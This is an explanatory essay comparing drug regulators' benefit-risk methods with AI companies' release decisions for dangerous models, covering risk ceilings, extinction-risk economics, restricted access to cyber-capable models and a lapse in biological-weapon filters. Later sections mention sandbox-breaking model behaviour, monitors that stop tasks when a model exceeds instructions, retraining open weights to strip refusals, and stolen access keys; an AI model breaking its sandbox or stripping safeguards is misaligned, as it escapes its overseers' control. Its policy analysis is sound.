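When a drug has several effects, researchers can score it on each one, weight the scores by importance and add them up. The epilepsy drug might compare with an existing drug like this, with 100 as the best score:

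| | Weight | New drug | Existing drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of seizures | 50% | 80 | 50 |
| Safety for bone marrow | 30% | 40 | 100 |
| Alertness during the day | 20% | 70 | 50 |
| Weighted total | | 66 | 65 |

The new drug scores one point higher than the other drug. If the researchers moved five percentage points of weight from seizures to bone marrow, the new drug would score 64 and the other 67.5, even though neither drug had changed.

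Researchers can get the weights from patients. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, surveyed 540 American adults with obesity. Respondents chose between weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, danger and other features. From these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to people and calculate the maximum risk they would accept for a benefit, which is the value of the benefit divided by the value lost with each unit of risk. If a certain weight loss adds 2 points to a device's appeal and each 0.01% risk of death takes away 0.5 points, people would accept a risk of up to 0.04% for that weight loss. The survey found that a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years in return for a 0.01% risk of death.

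The FDA used the survey when it considered Maestro, a pacemaker-like implant that reduces hunger. Maestro missed its goals in the main trial, but the FDA approved it, partly because the survey had found patients who would take more risk to lose weight, according to Citeline's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device*. RTI International, whose health research unit worked with the FDA on the survey, says this was the first time a patient preference study had influenced the approval of a new device. The FDA wrote in a blog post, quoted by JD Supra, that it may now approve a device for a subset of well-informed patients who value its benefits more than its risks.

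An average can obscure the fact that some people refuse to trade benefits against risks at all. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* describes a survey of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Some would accept a risk of up to 8% that the treatment would kill them in return for two more years without a relapse. The researchers could calculate this figure only for respondents who were willing to make such trades. Others mainly tried to keep the risk of death as low as possible, which is closer to setting a limit on risk than to weighing it against benefits.

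The patients in these surveys were considering risks to themselves. An AI company could run a similar survey, but a pandemic might kill people who had never used its model, so the company would need to ask them about that risk instead of its customers.

### How many useless drugs should get through?

Drug regulators can mistakenly approve a useless drug that did well in its trial by luck, or reject a good drug that did badly. The usual statistical standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease.

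Suppose 100 drugs reach their final trials and half of them work. With trials of conventional size, which detect a working drug 80% of the time, regulators using the 2.5% standard would approve about one useless drug and reject ten good ones. If they relaxed the standard to 8% without changing the trials, they would approve about four useless drugs and reject four good ones. The relaxed standard would be better if the two mistakes were equally bad, but worse if approving a useless drug were five times as bad as rejecting a good one.

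Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, made this kind of calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They looked for the trial design with the lowest expected cost, meaning damage to patients' health rather than money. In simplified form, they minimised this sum:

(chance that the drug is useless × chance that it passes × harm of approving it) + (chance that the drug works × chance that it fails × harm of rejecting it)

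They estimated the harms from national data on how much death and disability each disease causes. The more severe the disease, the worse it is to reject a drug that works. An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains that the full calculation also counts the people who receive ineffective treatment during the trial and assumes that ineffective drugs have side effects.

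For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard would give a useless drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, the chance would be 1.2% to 1.5%, which is lower than the usual standard allows. In the 2015 version, the figure was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. If the estimates of harm are right, the FDA's usual standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

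The pancreatic cancer figure depends a lot on how many of the drugs work. If only 10 of 100 candidates work, a 25% standard would let through 22 or 23 of the 90 useless ones. Most of the approved drugs would then be useless, and doctors would have trouble telling which to prescribe. The 25% standard also conflicts with the FDA's principle that patients' need for a treatment is not evidence that it works. Under a standard this loose, the second Elevidys trial would probably have counted as a success, although chance could easily explain its result.

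In *Patient-centered clinical trials*, Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues (2018) combined this method with patients' preferences and applied it to trial data on weight-loss devices. They found that the best standard can differ substantially from the usual one.

### Why the FDA still relies on judgment

Citeline's *Benefit-Risk Math* reported in 2019 that large drug companies had been pressing the FDA for more than a decade to adopt a quantitative formula, but that the agency had kept its basic method. Angelis and Phillips, two researchers at the London School of Economics, contrast this with Europe, where regulators and researchers have long explored quantitative analysis of drugs' benefits and risks.

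The FDA is sceptical of fully quantitative decisions because they would inevitably contain subjective judgments and assumptions, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. In the epilepsy example, the result depends on how much weight the researchers gave to effects on bone marrow, but a reader who sees only the totals of 66 and 65 might think they had measured a small advantage.

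But a reviewer who decides by judgment also gives some effects more weight than others, and doesn't have to write the weights down. So although the FDA's objection is a good reason not to let a total decide the case, it is a weak argument against publishing the weights.

Practice also differs within the agency. *Patient Preferences in Regulatory Benefit-Risk Assessments* describes the drug centre's approach to patients' views as more qualitative than that of the device centre, which sponsored the obesity survey. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that even for devices, only five completed decisions had included patient-preference data, partly because companies were unsure how to design a suitable study.

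### One invented model, four answers

In this invented case, a company has built a model that is very good at designing drugs. The model would bring the public $4 billion a year in benefits beyond what the best tools its users already have can provide. It could also help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses about $10 million as a typical American value for one life. At that value, the deaths alone would be a loss of about $10 trillion.

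The company's best guess is that the release would add a one in 10,000 chance of such a pandemic each year. A filter would remove 90% of the added risk. It would also block some legitimate research and so reduce the benefit by 5%, or $200 million a year.

Without the filter, the break-even probability, at which the expected harm equals the benefit, is $4 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or one in 2,500. With the filter, the benefit falls to $3.8 billion but only a tenth of the risk remains, so the probability before filtering could be as high as about one in 260. The company's guess is well below both figures. The expected surplus is $3 billion a year without the filter and $3.7 billion with it, so under the net-benefit rule the company should release the model with the filter.

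Now suppose the company's ceiling is one in 500,000 per year. Even with the filter, the risk is one in 100,000, five times the ceiling, so the company can't release the model under the fixed ceiling or the combined rule. For the gross-disproportion rule, suppose a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times the harm prevented. The filter costs $200 million and prevents $900 million in expected harm, so the company has to use it and may then release the model.

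Nobody could be confident in a guess of one in 10,000. Anthropic's own estimates for a biological attack were ranges, and multiplying the highest figures gives a result 400 times as large as multiplying the lowest. The next table therefore varies the probability for the invented model a thousandfold:

| Added yearly probability without the filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
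|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Release | Release with filter | Do not release | Do not release |
| Net benefit | Release | Release | Release with filter | Release with filter |
| Ceiling with weighing below it | Release | Release with filter | Do not release | Do not release |
| Gross disproportion | Release | Release with filter | Release with filter | Release with filter |

Under the net-benefit rule, the company should release the model in all four cases and add the filter if the probability is above about one in 45,000. Under the gross-disproportion rule, it has to add the filter at probabilities of about one in 450,000 or higher. None of the rules allows an unfiltered release at one in 10,000 or above, so people who disagree about the rules could at least agree on that.

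The two rules with a ceiling are much more sensitive to the risk estimate. The decision under them changes at one in 50,000, and no expert could reliably tell a risk of one in 40,000 from one in 60,000. At the company's best guess, applying the ceiling also means giving up an expected surplus of $3.7 billion a year. Supporters of the ceiling could reply that even the filtered model would cause ten deaths a year on average, mostly among people who never agreed to the risk, and that the company may have inflated the benefit.

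The net-benefit result at one in 1,000 depends heavily on the filter. Without it, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, far more than the benefit. The filter would have to remove at least 62% of the risk for a release to break even. If attackers found an easy way around it, a decision that looked safe across a thousandfold range would be wrong.

The fixed ceiling and the combined rule give the same answers here only because the model is so valuable. Suppose another model, which writes advertisements, is equally dangerous but worth only $5 million a year more than its rivals. Its filter also costs 5% of the benefit. If the added probability is one in 100,000, the filter reduces it to one in a million, which is under the ceiling, but the remaining expected harm is $10 million a year, about twice the benefit. The company could therefore release the model under the fixed ceiling but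 not under the combined rule. Under the gross-disproportion rule alone, it would have to add the filter but could then release the model even if the added probability before filtering were one in 1,000, which would leave an expected harm of $1 billion a year.

The break-even figure shows what someone must believe about the probability of the pandemic to support a decision, but the calculations don't estimate that probability. Anyone who favours releasing the drug-design model on net benefit must believe that the unfiltered probability is below about one in 260, or below about one in 2,600 if the true benefit is a tenth of the company's estimate. People can then argue about whether the evidence supports that belief.

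### Choosing the ceiling

The ceiling of one in 500,000 is as arbitrary as the other figures. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators in other industries have chosen their ceilings. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. A few, mainly in shipping, compared costs and benefits systematically. Most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country.

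Through copying, regulators have reached some agreement about the risk to a single person, which many limit to one in a million per year. They agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The invented ceiling is less strict than any of these limits, even though the pandemic would kill a thousand times as many people.

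Some regulators set much stricter probability limits for accidents that would kill more people. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in deaths. If an AI company applied this formula to a million deaths, the limit would be one in a quadrillion per year. Nobody could show that a model capable of advanced biology meets it. This is a reason not to blindly copy a formula meant for reactors, but it doesn't show that every such model is unacceptable.

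The ceiling also depends on which dangers, how many releases and what period it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90. If ten AI companies each released one model at a ceiling of one in 500,000, the combined risk would be about one in 50,000. A yearly limit suits a company's planning but could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

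Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgments that anyone setting a risk threshold has to make. The first is how to weigh harms against benefits. Shipping regulators used airlines' revenue to estimate how much society benefits from aviation for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

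The second judgment is how much the cost of safeguards should count. A regulator could set a laxer limit because safeguards are expensive, or keep a strict upper limit and consider costs only below it. The third is how to treat uncertainty. A stricter limit lets through fewer dangerous models but blocks more safe ones. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. They think regulators should ideally make these judgments, since companies have weaker incentives to protect the public.

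The company can use its risk threshold to set a capability threshold. It builds a risk model, which sets out the steps from an ability to a disaster, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000 per year, and experts think there is a 2% chance each year that a group will use the AI model to attempt an attack. The AI model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points, because 2% × 0.01% is one in 500,000. The company would set the capability threshold at the level of ability that gives this much help. If a filter blocks 90% of the help, the company can allow an ability that would add 0.1 percentage points without the filter.

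The last step is the hardest because an increase of 0.01 percentage points means one extra success in 10,000 attempts, and no company could run an experiment large enough to detect it. Testers have to measure something easier, such as the quality of volunteers' plans, and experts then guess how much a better plan would help a real attack. Companies also lack information about the attackers, though intelligence agencies may have it.

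A company that wants to release its model can therefore get the answer it wants by adjusting a few guesses. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about each step of a biological attack, from having the idea to releasing the germ, so that no one expert controls the total estimate. While estimates remain this poor, they also recommend that a risk threshold inform the decision but not determine it. For example, a company whose risk estimate exceeds the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests.

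Despite these problems, starting from risk has advantages over setting a threshold by ability alone. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly consider whether an ability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that is. The companies' thresholds can then be too strict where attackers are rare or defences are good. Measuring risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company is much stricter about biology than about cyberattacks.

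### Growth against extinction

The invented case counts every dollar of benefit equally. This is reasonable for $4 billion spread over a whole country, but not for an AI that would make everyone many times richer, because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Jones built a model to find out how much this matters when the danger is human extinction.

In his simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society has to choose how many years to run the AI. People keep what they have gained when it stops. Another year is worth the risk as long as

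growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American today, Jones puts this multiple at about six, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The first year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so it is worth running. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the multiple rises. Society should stop when it reaches ten.

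How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If gamma is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if gamma is 3, an eighth. Jones gets very different answers:

| Gamma | Years of running the AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
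|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With gamma at 1, society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but with gamma at 2, it should stop running the AI after less than five years. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12%, more than the gain, so society should not run the AI at all in any of the three cases.

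Jones also considered an AI that carries a one-time risk of extinction and then makes consumption infinite. When gamma is above 1, even infinite consumption gives people only limited wellbeing, so society should accept a risk of at most 7.1% if gamma is 2, and 2.6% if it is 3. For an AI that only raises growth to 10% a year, the limits are 4.9% and 1.9%.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. If the AI that raises growth to 10% also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29% with gamma at 2 and 26.5% with gamma at 3. This supports the view that a company should give a medical advance more weight than an equal increase in income.

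But these high figures depend on a debatable assumption. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, since it also prevents all later generations from existing. Jones acknowledges that this view could justify lower limits. When he gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if it also halves the death rate. Few people would accept a risk that high, which is a good reason to distrust the model over the very long term.

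The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. A later summary and extension, *The AI Dilemma*, added pauses to the choices. Its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists his follow-up paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

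With growth of 10% and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the first year of AI is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below about 1.7%. It is therefore worthwhile at a yearly risk of 1% but not at 2%. Jones calls these two risks "completely made up", though both are plausible. Economists can estimate how people value consumption and longer life, but they have no data from which to estimate the risk of extinction.

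## Limiting who may use a product

A company can usually limit who gets a product instead of releasing it to everyone or to no one. These limits change the benefits and harms the company has to compare.

Suppose a model that finds security flaws would help 1,000 security teams prevent 100 break-ins a year, and would help 20 criminal groups commit 150. Releasing it to everyone would add 50 break-ins a year. If the company instead vets applicants and admits 800 of the teams and two of the criminal groups, the release would prevent 80 break-ins and cause 15, assuming all teams are equally effective and so are all criminal groups. The vetting doesn't have to be very good, because the release would still prevent slightly more break-ins than it caused if ten of the criminal groups got in, though not if 11 did.

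The FDA reasons in a similar way when safeguards make a dangerous drug acceptable, as they did for natalizumab.

### Thalidomide with conditions

Some REMS programmes only require the manufacturer to send information to doctors or patients. Stricter ones let only certified doctors prescribe the drug and only certified pharmacies or hospitals dispense it. They may also require a laboratory test before each prescription, or a registry of patients whose health the manufacturer follows. By law, the FDA must not unduly burden patients' access to the drug, and manufacturers must report periodically on whether a programme is meeting its goals.

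Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma. It now has one of the strictest programmes for limiting who may use a drug, because a single dose during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects.

To prescribe thalidomide, a doctor must become certified and enrol each patient. A woman who could become pregnant normally has to use two forms of contraception, starting four weeks before treatment, and needs two negative pregnancy tests before her first prescription. She then takes a test every week for four weeks, and every two or four weeks after that. Men have to use condoms, because semen can contain the drug. The doctor gets an authorisation for each prescription, and a certified pharmacy checks it before dispensing at most 28 days' supply. If a patient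 becomes pregnant, she stops taking the drug and her doctor reports the pregnancy so that the manufacturer can follow the outcome.

These rules mainly protect a child who would get no benefit from the drug and cannot agree to the risk. They make it unlikely that anyone will take thalidomide during a pregnancy, though the drug remains just as toxic. A myeloma patient who cannot become pregnant still gets the full benefit, with some extra paperwork.

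### Conditions the FDA removed

The paperwork used to restrict a drug can harm patients. Clozapine helps some people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. Under its REMS, doctors had to report patients' blood counts, and pharmacies had to check that a patient was eligible before dispensing the drug. A missing report could interrupt a patient's treatment.

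In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting was unnecessary. The agency told doctors and pharmacies in February 2025 that it no longer expected them to take part, and formally ended the programme in June. It concluded that clozapine's benefits would outweigh the risk without the programme, and that ending it would reduce the burden on the health system and improve access. Clozapine still has a boxed warning, and the FDA still recommends regular blood tests.

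The FDA also ended the programmes for six CAR-T therapies that June. In these treatments, a laboratory engineers a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, and doctors return them to the body. The cells can set off a life-threatening immune reaction or damage the nervous system. The programmes had required hospitals to be certified and to keep an emergency drug on site. The FDA decided that the label, including a boxed warning, was now enough to inform doctors of the dangers. It also cut the time that patients should stay near the hospital from four weeks to two. Manufacturers must still follow patients for 15 years to look for new cancers.

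In both cases the patients themselves bore the risk, and doctors had years of experience in managing it. The case for ending thalidomide's programme is weaker because the unborn child has no say in taking the risk. But even a programme that protects other people can stop serving its purpose. An AI company's restriction would do so if free models gained the same dangerous ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview

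Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview from the start. It announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

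The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

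These counts measure flaws rather than prevented break-ins, so they resemble a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial. Some also come from the model's own estimates. In more than 1,000 open-source projects, Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were real but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

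The restriction gave defenders a head start, but many of them could not use all of it. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75. It expected more repairs soon, since most of the reports were recent, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that AI would probably let attackers overwhelm defenders in the near term because patching is slower than finding and exploiting flaws.

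Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In June 2026, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

The restriction probably came from a separate judgment rather than from Anthropic's safety policy. The July version of the policy has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, and the Glasswing announcement does not cite the policy. Anthropic explained in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. None of its published thresholds seems to have required it to hold back this valuable product, so it could have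 lifted the restriction without breaking a promise.

In effect, Anthropic weighed benefits and risks separately for different groups of users. It judged that the model would do more good than harm if Microsoft or the Linux Foundation used it, but not if the public did. The FDA does something similar when it approves a drug only for patients identified by a genetic test, except that the test mostly protects the patients themselves.

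### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra because its framework required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, on 20 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

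OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but withhold its most advanced cybersecurity functions from ordinary users. A small group of testers would get those functions first. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak Blue, the part of its programme for vetted security professionals that is meant for defensive work.

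For everyone else, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection. In tests where people or programs tried to get around its limits, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left separate filters to catch about one request in 12. OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher-risk. Other monitors checked Astra's reasoning and actions, and could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even when it was unrelated to security.

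By November OpenAI counted thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). It gave GPT-6 Cyber first to customers in Daybreak Red, the part of the programme for people who test systems by attacking them with permission. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised research. OpenAI added identity checks and made the model report back to the company more often during high-risk work. It also tightened the limits for ordinary users when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

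### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The user therefore loses only the difference in capability between the two models, much as a patient who can't have the strongest drug may still get a milder one.

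The safeguards can still block a lot of useful work. Fable blocks most biology research tasks, not just those that concern weapons. But Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and considers the new safeguards just as robust. If Anthropic is right, the earlier version was blocking many requests without improving safety. The FDA would treat this as a reason to revise the conditions.

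Anthropic also shares some of Mythos's benefits with people who cannot use the model directly. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos scan their code and suggest repairs. They receive the findings but cannot instruct the model to write an attack. Similarly, a hospital can give a patient a dangerous drug under supervision instead of sending the drug home with the patient. The method suits well-defined jobs such as repairing code, but it would be much less useful to a biologist who needs to ask a long series of unexpected questions.

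### Deciding who gets in

By December 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and is open to individuals as well as organisations. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or develop tools for them. Specialized Access is for a few teams that test systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving to this level. The programme has the same basic steps as thalidomide's:

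| | Thalidomide | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the group | Patients whose certified doctor has enrolled them, with stricter rules for those who could become pregnant | People who do security work, in three levels according to how dangerous the work is |
| Verifying it | Pregnancy tests, and certification of doctors and pharmacies | Identity or business checks, a description of the work, and proof of experience for teams that carry out attacks |
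| Monitoring use | Repeated tests, and a new authorisation for each supply | Stored conversations, automatic warnings and human review |
| Withdrawing access | The pharmacy refuses the next supply | Anthropic narrows or ends access whenever it sees a violation |

A pregnancy test detects the condition that makes thalidomide dangerous to a child, but checking the passport of someone who applies to use an AI model shows only who he is, not what he intends to do. Anthropic therefore relies on indirect evidence and requires stronger evidence as the danger rises. An individual applying for Defense Access needs a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to prove its record, for example with a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw, and confirm that it runs background checks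 on its staff. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government and limits each organisation to 25 users.

A trustworthy firm can still have a dishonest employee or lose a password. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at its suppliers had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, The Next Web reports. Anthropic closed the security gap the day it found out. Its verification programme requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

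Monitoring is easier for an AI company than for a drug company. A pharmacist does not see what happens to a capsule at home, but Anthropic can examine every request that passes through its computers. It normally requires members of the programme to let it store their data for this purpose, but it exempts some organisations that already have permission to use its strongest models without data storage. Misuse by them would be harder to detect afterwards.

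An AI company can also withdraw a product faster than a drug company can, because it can close an account at once instead of tracing a bad batch through wholesalers, pharmacies and patients' homes. Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government's export control order in June 2026. Cyber Security News dates the suspension to 12 June. Customers had no earlier supply to keep using, because the models had never left Anthropic's control.

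### Why nobody can recall a copied model

Limits on who may use an AI model depend on the company keeping the only copies of its weights. Someone who steals a box of pills has only that box, but someone who copies the weights can easily make a thousand more copies. The company may not notice the theft, because it still has the original. The thief runs the stolen model on their own computers, so the company can't cut off access by closing an account, and the model doesn't expire as pills do.

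When a company publishes a model's weights, most of its safeguards are not included, because filtering and logging run separately on the company's computers. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but someone with the weights can retrain it to comply. The company also cannot recall the model, because it cannot delete the copies that people have downloaded.

A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic can block the accounts involved, but it cannot remove what the second model has already learned.

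Defenders can sometimes reduce the harm a stolen model does, even though they can't get it back. The model is much less useful to an attacker if software companies have already used their early access to fix the flaws it would find.

### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. The lapse lasted from the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

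Outside vendors had chosen these people, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone trying to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have gotten a job with one of them before April 2026. A software setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters on this traffic and the records that would have alerted a reviewer.

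Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the period, and it marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tested the model's limits. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served both good and bad purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

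That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Sonnet 5 could have missed a dangerous request that someone had disguised or split into harmless-looking parts, and Anthropic's staff read only 92 conversations. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are other such gaps. It also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not considered these platforms, and now rates the risk its models posed then as low rather than very low. The higher rating weakens its reason for having made only a brief case for the benefits.

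The incident shows that an estimate of residual risk can be wrong even if the tests of a filter are accurate. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests stops only 81% if it does not run on a tenth of the traffic. If attackers learn where it is missing, it stops none of their requests. The makers of thalidomide face a similar problem if a pharmacy skips the checks, but that affects only the pharmacy's own customers, while one wrong setting at Anthropic affected tens of thousands of people for almost a year.

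### Who gets left out

Restricted release lets a company decide which defenders get its best tools first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). A security firm outside the programme had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had been launch partners, and a hospital with one overworked technician was unlikely to get in.

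The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers make a similar complaint about Daybreak Blue. They argue that its limits put them at a disadvantage against criminals, who can use open-weight models with the protections removed. The complaint becomes stronger as open-weight models get closer to OpenAI's in ability, because the limits then prevent less harm but still hamper defenders.

The companies can answer that most people benefit from better security without using the model. A hospital gets the repairs to Firefox even if nobody there uses Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack on the partner's code could affect more than 100 million people, so giving these partners early access protects far more people than a lottery among all applicants would. Public agencies have also used restricted models to protect others. *Strengthening NATO and allied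 cyber defenses with AI* describes how Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in widely used network equipment. The manufacturer's repairs stopped attacks that were already under way.

This is a good reply for software that many organisations share, but it doesn't help much with a hospital's own badly configured network, which no outside supplier can repair. OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which could help some organisations in this position. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Opening Defense Access to individuals was a step towards reaching them, and it answers the objection better than the original list of about 50 partners could.

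Even if the order of access is sensible, it matters who sets it. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the company has a financial interest in whom it approves. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including a risk that a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. These concerns are reasonable, but Anthropic alone applies them at most levels of access. The US government helps decide which organisations, at home and abroad, receive the least restricted version.

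Thalidomide's programme is fairer in this respect because the FDA approves the rules, and any doctor or patient who meets them can take part, even if the manufacturer would rather exclude them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. That body could also decide disputes about access. For now, a rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but Anthropic's rules provide no appeal outside the company.
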